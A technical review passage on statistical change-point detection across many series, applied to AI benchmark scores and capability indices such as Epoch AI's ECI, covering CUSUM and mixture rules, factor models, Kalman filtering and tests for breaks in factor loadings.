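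*Finite sample change point inference and identification for high-dimensional mean vectors* (2017) uses random multipliers for the maximum test and shows that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of series only through logarithms. *A robust bootstrap change point test for high-dimensional location parameter* (2019) compares pairs of observations and can limit the influence of outliers, for example by recording only which of the two is larger. The test in *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* signals only when a shift exceeds a size set beforehand, so an analyst can use it to ignore trivial shifts.

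Resampling can't make up for a very short record. Fifty dates in blocks of five give ten blocks, and twelve quarterly values in blocks of three give four. With so few blocks, the analyst can't tell whether a run of high residuals comes from serial dependence or a break.

### Records with more than one break

A test designed for one break can miss two that partly cancel. Suppose a series rises by one standard deviation after date 20 of 50 and falls back after date 30. At date 20, the CUSUM for the whole record has an expected value of only 1.15, because most of the later dates are back at the old level. Comparing the ten dates up to date 20 with the ten after it raises the expected value to 2.24.

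Binary segmentation searches the whole record for the strongest break, splits the record there and repeats the search in each part. It can therefore fail at the first step if the effects of several breaks cancel out. Wild binary segmentation tests many randomly chosen windows, some of which should contain only one break, and splits the record at the strongest break found in any of them.

Wang and Samworth used this approach on simulated records with 200 series, 2,000 dates and three breaks, each affecting the same 40 series. The inspect method found exactly three breaks in 72 of 100 records, while the scan found only two in 72 of 100. When the shifts were a third smaller, inspect found all three breaks in 34 records and the scan found all three in 3.

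Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2020), in *Optimal multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional data*, search systematically instead of randomly. At each of many dates, they compare the r dates before with the r dates after, for r = 1, 2, 4 and so on. On each of these windows, they run one test for dense breaks and others for sparse ones. Starting with the shortest windows, they keep each one in which a test detects a break, unless it overlaps a shorter one they have already kept. They merge overlapping windows of the same length and place a break at the centre of each remaining stretch. If none of the tests gives a false alarm, this procedure can't report more breaks than there were.

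They measure the strength of a break by rΔ², where r is now the distance to the nearest other break or end of the record and Δ² is the sum of the squared shifts. Constant factors aside, a break is detectable if rΔ² exceeds

s log(1 + (√p/s)√(log(n/r))) + log(n/r).

Pilliat and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The requirement contains log(n/r), whereas the one for a single break can use log log(2n/r), because with several breaks the analyst must search every combination of position and window length. For breaks five dates apart in a 50-date record, the two terms are 2.3 and 1.1.

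Having few dates between breaks usually matters more. With five dates on each side of a break, the effective sample size is 2.5, compared with 12.5 for 25 dates on each side, so the shift has to be 2.2 times as large to produce the same CUSUM. Only about four quarterly values separate the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 from the acceleration reported since October 2025. With four quarters on each side of a second break, a shift of one standard deviation in a series gives an expected CUSUM of 1.4.

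## Monitoring many series when the affected ones are unknown

Charts designed for a few series need either a covariance matrix or an expected direction of shift. An analyst who follows dozens of benchmarks usually has too few releases to estimate the matrix and doesn't know which benchmarks a break will affect. The methods below measure the evidence in each series separately, then combine it in ways meant to limit the noise that unaffected series add.

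### The largest CUSUM or the sum of them

The simplest rule is to run Page's CUSUM on every series and signal when the largest CUSUM passes a limit. In *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, Mei (2010) proposed signalling when the sum of the CUSUMs passes a limit.

Setting k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With that setting and ten independent series, a limit of about 5.8 on the largest CUSUM, or about 14 on the sum of all ten, gives an average of roughly 200 readings before a false alarm. If one series rises by one standard deviation, its CUSUM averages 6.5 after twelve readings, which is above the first limit. The other nine average about 0.5 each, so the sum averages only 11, below the second limit. If all ten series rise by that much, each CUSUM averages only 1.9 after three readings, but the sum averages 19, which is already above the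 second limit.

Mei proved that, for every combination of affected series, the ratio of the sum's delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become very rare. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, point out that this guarantee covers only the ratio, so the difference between the two delays, measured in readings, can still grow without limit.

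One compromise is to subtract a constant from each CUSUM, set negative results to zero and add up the rest. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016) tested this with 100 series in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*. A larger constant shortened the detection delay when few series shifted and lengthened it when many did.

### Assuming that a fraction of the series shifted

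Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, start from the assumption that a break affects each series with probability p₀. For a candidate break n readings ago, the analyst adds up a series' last n residuals, divides by √n and sets a negative result to zero. Calling the result z, the series' score is

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(z²/2)).

The analyst adds the scores across series for each candidate date in a window and signals a break when the largest total passes a limit. With p₀ = 1, the score is z²/2, so a z of 3 counts nine times as much as a z of 1. With p₀ = 0.1, a z of 3 counts 36 times as much, which suppresses most of the noise from unaffected series.

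Suppose three of twenty benchmarks rise by 1.5 standard deviations. After four releases, their z values should average 3. In the invented example below, they are 3.3, 3.1 and 2.6. Eight of the other benchmarks have z values between 0.2 and 1.4, and nine have values between −1.6 and 0. The analyst sets the negative values to zero except in the plain sum. The limits allow a 0.5% chance of a false alarm if the noise is independent and the analyst looks only at the latest four releases.

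| Rule | Value | Limit | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest z | 3.3 | 3.5 | No |
| Sum of all z, divided by √20 | 2.0 | 2.6 | No |
| Mixture score, p₀ = 1 | 16.5 | 13.4 | Yes |
| Mixture score, p₀ = 0.1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | Yes |

The two mixture scores agree because three affected series out of twenty is a fairly large fraction. Lower values of p₀ help more when a smaller share of the series is affected.

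Xie and Siegmund derived a formula for the average run length, so the analyst can set the limit without long simulations. For 100 series and p₀ = 0.1, the formula gives a run length of 5,000 at a limit of 19.5, and simulation gave 4,968. The detection delay is roughly twice the limit divided by the signal strength. Performance is fairly insensitive to the choice of p₀, and setting it too high tends to do less harm than setting it too low. Fellouris and Sokolov proved that, for any choice of p₀, the extra delay from not knowing the affected series stays bounded as false alarms become rarer. They also warn against interpreting p₀ as the true share of affected series.

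An analyst who doesn't know what share of the series will shift can run two charts side by side, each assuming a different share, p₀. With 400 series, Xie and Siegmund paired a chart using p₀ = 0.02 with one using p₀ = 0.33. When two series shifted by one standard deviation, the pair detected the change after 22.9 readings on average, compared with 27.1 for a single chart using p₀ = 0.1.

These scores are designed to detect a jump in a series' average. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, adapted the mixture to series whose averages start to drift at unknown rates, which more closely resembles a change in the pace of AI progress. Their method still assumes a known, constant average before the break, so an analyst must first subtract a reliable baseline.

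### How short the delay can be

Chan (2015) derived the shortest possible detection delay as the number of series becomes very large, in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*. If a large enough share of the series shift, a rule can detect the break at the first reading. With a smaller share, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of series. If fewer than about log γ series shift, where γ is the required average run length, the delay is roughly proportional to log γ divided by the number of affected series. For γ = 5,000, log γ is about 8.5.

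Chan's own rule achieves these delays by replacing the mixture score with

log(1 + p₀(0.83 exp(z²/4) − 1)).

Dividing z² by 4 instead of 2 makes the score grow more slowly, so one extreme series has less influence. Chan recommends a p₀ of about 1/√N for N series, or √(log γ/N) when the required average run length, γ, is very long. A limit of log(4γ² + 2γ) guarantees an average run length of at least γ if the noise is independent and normally distributed. This limit is very conservative. For 100 series, γ = 5,000 and p₀ = 0.1, it is 18.4, but 4.25 was enough in simulation.

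The table gives published detection delays for 100 independent series, some of which rise by one standard deviation. Every rule has an average run length of about 5,000 readings.

| Series that rose | Largest CUSUM | Sum of CUSUMs | Sum after subtracting 4.6 from each | Xie and Siegmund, p₀ = 0.1 | Chan, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 25.2 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 13.4 |
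| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The two simple rules perform equally well when about five series are affected. Chan's rule is close to the best in every row, but an analyst who knew which three series would rise could detect the shift in about five readings instead of 13.

The sum of CUSUMs does relatively better when series shift at different times, because each CUSUM estimates a separate starting date for its series. In one of Chan's simulations with staggered shifts of one standard deviation, the sum took 11.9 readings to detect the shifts, compared with 10.4 for Chan's rule with p₀ = 0.3.

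### Updating without storing the past

The mixture rules must store recent readings and recheck every candidate date. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, avoid this with a method called ocd, which keeps only running totals. It uses each series in turn as an "anchor" to estimate how long ago a break occurred, and tries a range of positive and negative shift sizes b. For each anchor and each b, the analyst does the following at every reading:

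1. Add the new residuals of all the series to their running sums, and add one to the count t.
2. Calculate bA − b²t/2, where A is the anchor's own running sum. This is Page's CUSUM on a different scale.
3. If the result is zero or negative, reset the count and all the sums to zero.

The count t then estimates the time since the break, and the running sums show how far every other series has moved in that time. The analyst signals a break if any of three statistics passes its limit:

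- The largest value from step 2 detects a break concentrated in one series.
- The sum of A²/t over all series except the anchor, at its highest for any anchor and b, detects a dense break.
- The same sum, restricted to series in which |A|/√t is at least √(2 log p), detects a sparse break among p series.

Running all three lets the method adapt to an unknown number of affected series. For twenty benchmarks, the cut-off in the sparse statistic is 2.45. If the benchmark at 3.3 in the earlier example is the anchor and t is 4, that statistic is 3.1² + 2.6² = 16.4, and the 17 unaffected benchmarks add nothing to it.

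The main tuning choice is β, the smallest length of shift worth detecting, which sets the range of b. The choice of β has little effect on the detection delay. With ten of 100 series affected and a shift of length 1, the delay was 50 readings when β was correct, 47 when it was four times too large and 55 when it was four times too small.

Chen and colleagues give formulas for limits that guarantee an average run length of at least γ. For a close variant of ocd, those limits also keep the chance of a false alarm in the first m readings below m/(4γ). With γ = 200, the chance of a false alarm over 60 releases is at most 7.5%. In practice, they recommend less cautious limits set by simulation. The analyst simulates many records of γ readings without a break and chooses limits that 37% of the records never cross. Waiting times for false alarms are roughly exponential, so this gives an average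 run length of about γ.

The next table compares delays for 100 series at an average run length of 5,000. The shifts differ in size and sign across the affected series.

| Series that shifted | Length of shift | ocd | Sum of CUSUMs | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 175 | 383 | 194 | 164 |
| 100 | 2 | 19.4 | 72.7 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
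| 100 | 0.5 | 288 | 835 | 527 | 756 |

The biggest gains of ocd over the mixture rules come with small, dense shifts, partly because those rules looked back only 200 readings. AI series rarely have 200 readings, so this advantage matters little for them. The saving in storage also matters little, because the data on every frontier release so far would fit in a spreadsheet. The ability of ocd to look for sparse and dense breaks together is still useful.

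### Naming the affected series

*Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2021) extends ocd with ocd_CI, a method that adds a list of affected series and a range of dates for the break. After an alarm, the analyst picks the anchor and shift size with the strongest evidence in the other series, then lists every series whose |A|/√t is far enough above zero. For each listed series, the analyst calculates the earliest plausible break date from its CUSUM and a cautious estimate of its shift. The interval runs from the latest of those dates to the alarm.

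A 95% interval contains the true date at least 95% of the time if the underlying detector meets conditions on false alarms and delay. In simulations with 100 series, two of which shifted by a combined length of 2, ocd took an average of 12.6 readings to signal. The intervals averaged 34 readings wide and covered the break 97% of the time. An offline method applied to the same records after each alarm produced intervals that averaged 475 readings wide and covered the break 83% of the time. Offline methods are designed for plenty of data on both sides of a break, but a good detector stops soon after the break, so little data follows it.

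The list of affected series also has a guarantee against including unaffected ones, and it needs no extra data. Finding all the affected series takes much more data. When five of 100 series shifted by a combined length of 2, the method found all five in 98% of simulations, but it needed almost 90 further readings. At three frontier releases a quarter, that would take more than seven years. So if a benchmark is not on the list at the time of an alarm, that is weak evidence that it did not change.

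Chen and colleagues also applied the method to weekly deaths in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. It signalled a break in the week ending 28 March 2020, with an interval covering that week and the one before. Its list of affected states contained New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Michigan and Louisiana, although Covid-19 had reached other states too.

### When one release updates every series

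Most of these guarantees assume independent series, a known baseline and independent readings at regular intervals. AI data meet none of these conditions, and one model can supply twenty new scores on the same day. If the noise in the twenty benchmarks had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the second rule in the earlier example would give a false alarm 21% of the time instead of 0.5%.

Errors in the baseline also cause false alarms. If the analyst estimates each benchmark's average from eight earlier releases, the false-alarm rate for the largest z rises from 0.5% to about 4%, even with independent noise. *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2026) compares new data with a baseline sample of limited size instead of assuming a known average. It also allows for breaks that reach a few series at different times. However, its limits rely on a large-sample approximation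 that may not hold for a dozen releases.

The guarantee for ocd_CI's intervals allows any correlation between series but requires readings to be independent over time. Simulations with correlated series supported the guarantee, but the series were in a fixed order and their correlations weakened with distance in that order. AI benchmarks have no such order.

One fix is to whiten the residuals, multiplying each vector of them by Σ^(−1/2) to make the noise uncorrelated. With twenty benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, a rise of one standard deviation in three of them becomes a rise of 1.25 in those three and a fall of 0.17 in the rest. This makes the sparse break easier to detect, but unaffected benchmarks now appear to move. If all twenty rise by one standard deviation, whitening shrinks each rise to 0.31. Whitening also requires estimating 190 correlations.

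Removing the common movement first is simpler. Liu, Zhang and Mei recommend modelling normal behaviour across all the series and monitoring what the model leaves unexplained. The crudest version subtracts the average residual of all the benchmarks at each release. In the same example, the three affected benchmarks then stand 1.23 standard deviations above their old level. That is almost as much as after whitening, and it requires no estimate of individual correlations. But this method removes a general acceleration, as subtracting the median does, so the analyst needs a separate chart of the average to detect one.

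The last fix is to treat each release as one block, with all of a model's scores entered as a single reading. Four models with twenty scores each then count as four readings instead of eighty, or fewer if models released together share a reading. To set the limits, the analyst resamples whole releases from the baseline period, which preserves the correlation between benchmarks but not any dependence between successive releases. A baseline of twelve releases gives only twelve different sets of scores to resample, too few to estimate how extreme a one-in-200 release would be.

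## Combining many benchmarks into one capability factor

An analyst can combine dozens of benchmarks into one estimate of capability at each date and test that estimate for a break, instead of testing each benchmark separately. This assumes that a single unobserved quantity, the common factor, affects scores on all the benchmarks, by an amount specific to each. The ECI relies on this assumption.

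### The factor model

Let yᵢₜ be the score on benchmark i at date t, in logits and measured from that benchmark's average. The factor model is

yᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ,

where f is the common factor, λᵢ is the benchmark's loading and e is noise that affects that benchmark alone. When f rises by one unit, a benchmark with a loading of 2 rises by two logits and one with a loading of 0.5 rises by half a logit.

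Because the noise terms are independent of each other, benchmarks correlate only through the factor. If f has unit variance, the covariance between benchmarks i and j is λᵢλⱼ. For ten benchmarks, the analyst estimates ten loadings and ten noise variances, rather than the 55 distinct entries of an unrestricted covariance matrix.

If ψᵢ is the noise variance of benchmark i, the best estimate of the factor at one date is

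Σ(λᵢyᵢ/ψᵢ) / Σ(λᵢ²/ψᵢ),

and its error variance is 1/Σ(λᵢ²/ψᵢ). That variance keeps falling as the analyst adds benchmarks, which may seem to contradict the earlier result that pooling series with correlation ρ never gives more than 1/ρ times the signal strength of one. The two results fit together because the factor includes everything that moves the benchmarks jointly, shared noise as well as capability. A late release, for example, lowers every benchmark and the factor with them, and more benchmarks would only measure that dip more precisely.

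### How the ECI is built

Ho and colleagues write a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), so its logit is αC − αD. The slope α is therefore the loading, and the capability C is the factor, which has one value per model instead of one per date.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
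|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Model B also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, one logit below the halfway point, so the hard benchmark has difficulty 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. Model C is therefore four units above model A, but this comparison depends entirely on model B because only model B took both benchmarks.

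With real data, the links between models are slightly inconsistent, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. They had 253 quantities to estimate and only about five scores per quantity. They suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on those were close to zero, where the curve is almost flat.

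Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a range of plausible values for each AI model's capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main benefit. The Bayesian version also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks count for less. It includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects.

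How much a benchmark affects a model's ECI depends on how capable the model is. A small gain in capability noticeably changes a score near 50% but hardly changes one near 100%. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would give about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score about a model with an ECI of 145, but a WeirdML score would give nearly three times as much about a model with an ECI of 170. The benchmarks that determine the ECI of frontier models therefore change as those models improve.

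### Choosing an origin and a scale

The scores alone do not determine the units of capability. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences C − D the same. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing the slopes by ten also leaves every predicted score unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and they usually solve it by fixing two quantities by convention.

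Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, by setting its slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the current ECI, Epoch AI fits the model so that the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because both scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty on the published scale, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to these two.

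Stretching the scale changes every growth rate by the same factor, so it can't create or hide a break. But new data can change the estimated gap between the two reference models, and Epoch AI may replace them, according to its *FAQ*. An analyst should therefore take the whole history from one fit rather than join ECI scores published at different times.

### Why a split benchmark counts twice

Suppose three benchmarks put a model's capability at 148, 150 and 158, each with a standard error of 6 points. Their average is 152, with a standard error of 3.5. Suppose the publisher of the third benchmark then reports it as two halves, and both put the model at 158. A least-squares fit treats each half as a full benchmark, so the average rises to 153.5 and the calculated standard error falls to 3.0, although nobody has collected new data.

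If the third result is high because the model happens to suit that test, both halves share the same error. That test then gets half the total weight, and the true standard error is 3.7, higher than before the split. A fit that estimates noise levels corrects for this only if the halves are noisier than the whole, which they would be if all the error came from having too few questions.

Epoch AI's data contain near-duplicates, such as separate entries for two difficulty levels of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In break detection, an index with many coding benchmarks can make an acceleration in coding look like an acceleration in general capability.

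### Letting the factor follow a trend

Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, so if the ECI frontier rises in a straight line, that is a finding and not a product of the method. But a new model with few scores gets a very uncertain estimate, even when earlier releases give a good idea of how capable it should be.

A dynamic factor model uses that information. It adds a rule for how the factor moves from a date s to a later date t:

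fₜ = fₛ + g(t − s) + w,

where g is the growth rate and w is a random departure with variance q(t − s). The factor here is the capability of the frontier, and each score of a record-setting model is a noisy reading of it.

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, updates the estimate whenever a score arrives. Suppose the frontier stood at 160 points three months ago, with an error variance of 1. It grows by 14 points a year, and the random departures add a variance of 4 a year. A new record-setting model then scores 69% on a benchmark with slope 0.1 and difficulty 158.5. The noise in that score has a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. The analyst:

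1. Predicts the factor. A quarter of a year adds 3.5 points of growth and a variance of 1, so the prediction is 163.5 with a variance of 2.
2. Converts the score into ECI points. The logit of 69% is 0.8, and 158.5 + 0.8/0.1 = 166.5. The noise is 0.2/0.1 = 2 points, which is a variance of 4.
3. Calculates how much weight the score deserves, which is the prediction's share of the total variance: 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3.
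4. Moves the prediction by that fraction of the surprise. The score was 3 points higher than predicted, so the new estimate is 163.5 + 3/3 = 164.5. Its variance is 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1.33.

If the same model's score on a second benchmark gives an estimate of 162.5, also with a variance of 4, the analyst can skip the first step because no time has passed. The new score gets a weight of 1.33/5.33 = 1/4, so the combined estimate falls to 164.0 and its variance falls to 1.

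When no score arrives for a quarter, the analyst carries out only the first step and the variance grows. The analyst doesn't have to fill in the missing score, so the filter avoids the false alarms that interpolated values cause. The analyst can also add or drop benchmarks, after estimating their slopes and difficulties. If an evaluator tests an old model late, the analyst can rerun the filter from that model's release date. A related algorithm, the Kalman smoother, uses later scores to improve earlier estimates once the record is complete.

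A model that is unusually strong for its date raises all its scores at once, so the analyst should add a term for each release. Without that term, the analyst would calculate a standard error of 0.45 points for the frontier from twenty scores from one model, each with a variance of 4. If releases scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as they do on the ECI, the true standard error is nearly 1.3.

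The analyst also chooses q. In the example, the 3-point surprise is 1.2 standard deviations. If q were 36 instead of 4, the same surprise would be only 0.8 standard deviations, and the estimate would jump to 165.6. A filter with a large q follows the data closely and treats an acceleration as ordinary random movement. The analyst can estimate g and q by maximum likelihood from a period before any suspected break, then use the later surprises to test whether the factor's trend has changed.

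### Whether one factor is enough

A single factor summarises benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues found that their model explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. When they used estimated capability to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons for held-out AI models, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

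However, the link between capability and time horizons may not be linear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest horizon was 22 minutes in September 2024, so this effect should have slowed the growth of horizons soon afterwards and can't explain why it sped up.

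Zhu's study of a public leaderboard tested the single factor more directly. It covered 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but the main tests used the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitate paid or multi-step work.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares the variance each factor explains with what random data of the same size would produce. The largest factor had a value of 9.53 out of 12, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The next had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first factor met the criterion for keeping.

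Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor would by definition account for 100% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of that variance. Release date explained about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505), so Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark and refitted the factors. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no fall.

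Zhu also hid one work-related benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with linear prediction methods, and it also held for the other eight benchmarks. It reversed with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall. Some structure beyond a single index probably exists, but 96 configurations are too few to identify it.

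*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with answers to individual questions from over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It compared six possible structures. In the table, misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) is how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. Prediction (AUC, higher is better) is the chance that the structure ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in data not used for fitting.

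| Structure | Abilities assumed | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | One behind every answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general one that drives one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general one plus an unrelated extra one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
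| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the extra ones may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which did well on both measures. Independent factors predicted equally well but did not explain the correlations between benchmarks. The general factor in the bifactor model was strong and stable, so an index like the ECI is still justified, but each benchmark also measures something specific to it.

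A frontier series may be especially sensitive to that extra part because it contains only models from the very top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, about 90% of the top 10% stayed in that group, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The effect may be weaker in a frontier series, since many of these open models are slight variations on the same few originals and their scores may be closer together than those of successive frontier records.

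The extra dimension can also reflect what a company chooses to work on. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmarks that capture the most variance, to the ECI's data. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of computer use and other multi-step work, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The analysis filled in missing scores using similar benchmark results, which may have exaggerated the first component.

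The number of factors a study finds also depends on which tests it includes. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks, ten of them about safety, and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Other studies that Zhu cites found three factors in 27 tasks and eight in 44 benchmarks. An index made mostly of reasoning, coding and mathematics tests can't reveal a dimension that none of its tests measure.

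### A factor across models and a factor over time

All these studies compare models with one another and show that a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others. Joint break detection instead requires that when progress on one task speeds up, progress on the others does too.

Two scores can be highly correlated without speeding up together. Suppose, as an invented example, that coding and mathematics scores each rise by 10 points a year because companies work on both, with separate teams and separate data. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Over three years of releases, the correlation between the two scores is 0.95, entirely because later models are better at both. In the fourth year, coding speeds up to 15 points a year while mathematics stays at 10. The correlation over all four years rises to about 0.97, so the single factor looks stronger. An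 equally weighted index speeds up from 10 to 12.5 points a year, and an analyst might report a general acceleration when only coding sped up.

Correlations between real benchmarks have some of this problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and it was almost as high between subject categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). But, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks with sparse results over long periods tend to show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The relationship between Ho and colleagues' index and time horizons has the same problem.

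The analysis of the Claude dimension describes two explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A break in the underlying ability would affect every benchmark in the deep world, but in the contingent world a breakthrough in coding could leave mathematics unchanged. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

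Removing the effect of release date, as Zhu did, leaves mostly a comparison between large and small models, or between high and low reasoning settings, at about the same date. This does not settle whether the benchmarks share one capability factor. A dynamic factor model fitted to rising scores does not settle it either, because the shared trend will produce high loadings on its own.

The frontier's quarterly growth on each benchmark would be more direct evidence. If a common factor drives changes in pace, growth in coding and mathematics should be unusually fast in the same quarters. But a dozen quarters would give only a rough estimate of the correlation between the two growth rates, and many benchmarks reach their ceiling before they provide that many quarters of useful data.

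## Testing whether the common factor itself has changed course

An index like the ECI is estimated from benchmark scores, so it can speed up even if AI capability isn't growing faster. The loadings may have changed, so that some benchmarks respond more strongly to the same gain in capability, perhaps because companies have started training models on similar tasks. Or a new factor, such as skill at operating software, may have started to raise some scores but not others.

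### Three events that look alike

Suppose benchmark A has a loading of 1 and benchmark B has a loading of 0.5. The factor rises by one unit each quarter, so A gains 1 logit per quarter and B gains 0.5. The factor is at zero when the break occurs, so a new loading would change a benchmark's slope without also causing a jump.

| What changed | Quarterly gain in A | Quarterly gain in B |
|---|---|---|
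| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The factor rises twice as fast | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both loadings double | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Only B's loading doubles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A new factor adds 0.5 a quarter to B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Benchmark data cannot distinguish faster growth in the factor from a doubling of both loadings, because (2λᵢ)fₜ = λᵢ(2fₜ). The scores do not determine the ECI's units for the same reason. This holds for any number of benchmarks if all their loadings change in proportion. The ECI gives each benchmark one slope for the whole record, so by convention it counts a proportional change as a change in capability. If every benchmark had become easier to train for, only evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as how well models do real work, could show it.

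The last two rows also have the same average gains, but the fluctuations around those averages differ. When the original factor rises by an extra unit in one quarter, B gains an extra logit if its loading has doubled, but only an extra half logit if a new factor is responsible. With noisy scores, an analyst would need many quarters to notice the difference.

Checking whether the factor alone can explain a change is easier. The analyst keeps the old loadings and estimates the factor's new growth by least squares. If only B's loading has doubled, the estimate is (1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0)/(1² + 0.5²) = 1.2 units a quarter. The predicted gains are then 1.2 in A and 0.6 in B, but both series gain 1.0, so A falls short by 0.2 and B exceeds its prediction by 0.4. If only the factor had changed, both differences would be zero apart from noise.

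Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, base two tests on this idea. They write the new loadings as Λ₂ = Λ₁Z + W, where Z stretches or mixes the old loadings and W is the remainder. They attribute Z to the factors and W to the loadings, and test each separately at a break date the analyst supplies. In 124 quarterly US series, they estimated that the total variance of the factors fell by over 60% in the Great Moderation, when the US economy became less volatile in the 1980s. The attribution is a convention, however. In the example, Z is 1.2 even though the factor did not change.

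### What the econometric tests can separate

Most tests for breaks in factor models estimate the factors by principal components, using the whole record. Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, showed that ignoring a break in the loadings can double the apparent number of factors. If the loadings of A and B go from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1), one factor with constant loadings cannot fit both periods, but two can, one that moves only before the break and one that moves only after it. Economists call these pseudo-factors. If all the loadings change by the same proportion, no extra factor appears, because the change only rescales the existing factor.

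Breitung and Eickmeier test one series at a time, so their test can identify the benchmarks whose loadings changed. They regress the series on the estimated factors, once with a single set of loadings and once with separate loadings before and after a given date, and compare the fits. The published version (2011) extends the test to unknown dates. However, the extra pseudo-factor can absorb the break the analyst is looking for. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that the test's power can fall as the break gets larger. A change in some series can also distort the estimated factors and make a stable series appear to break.

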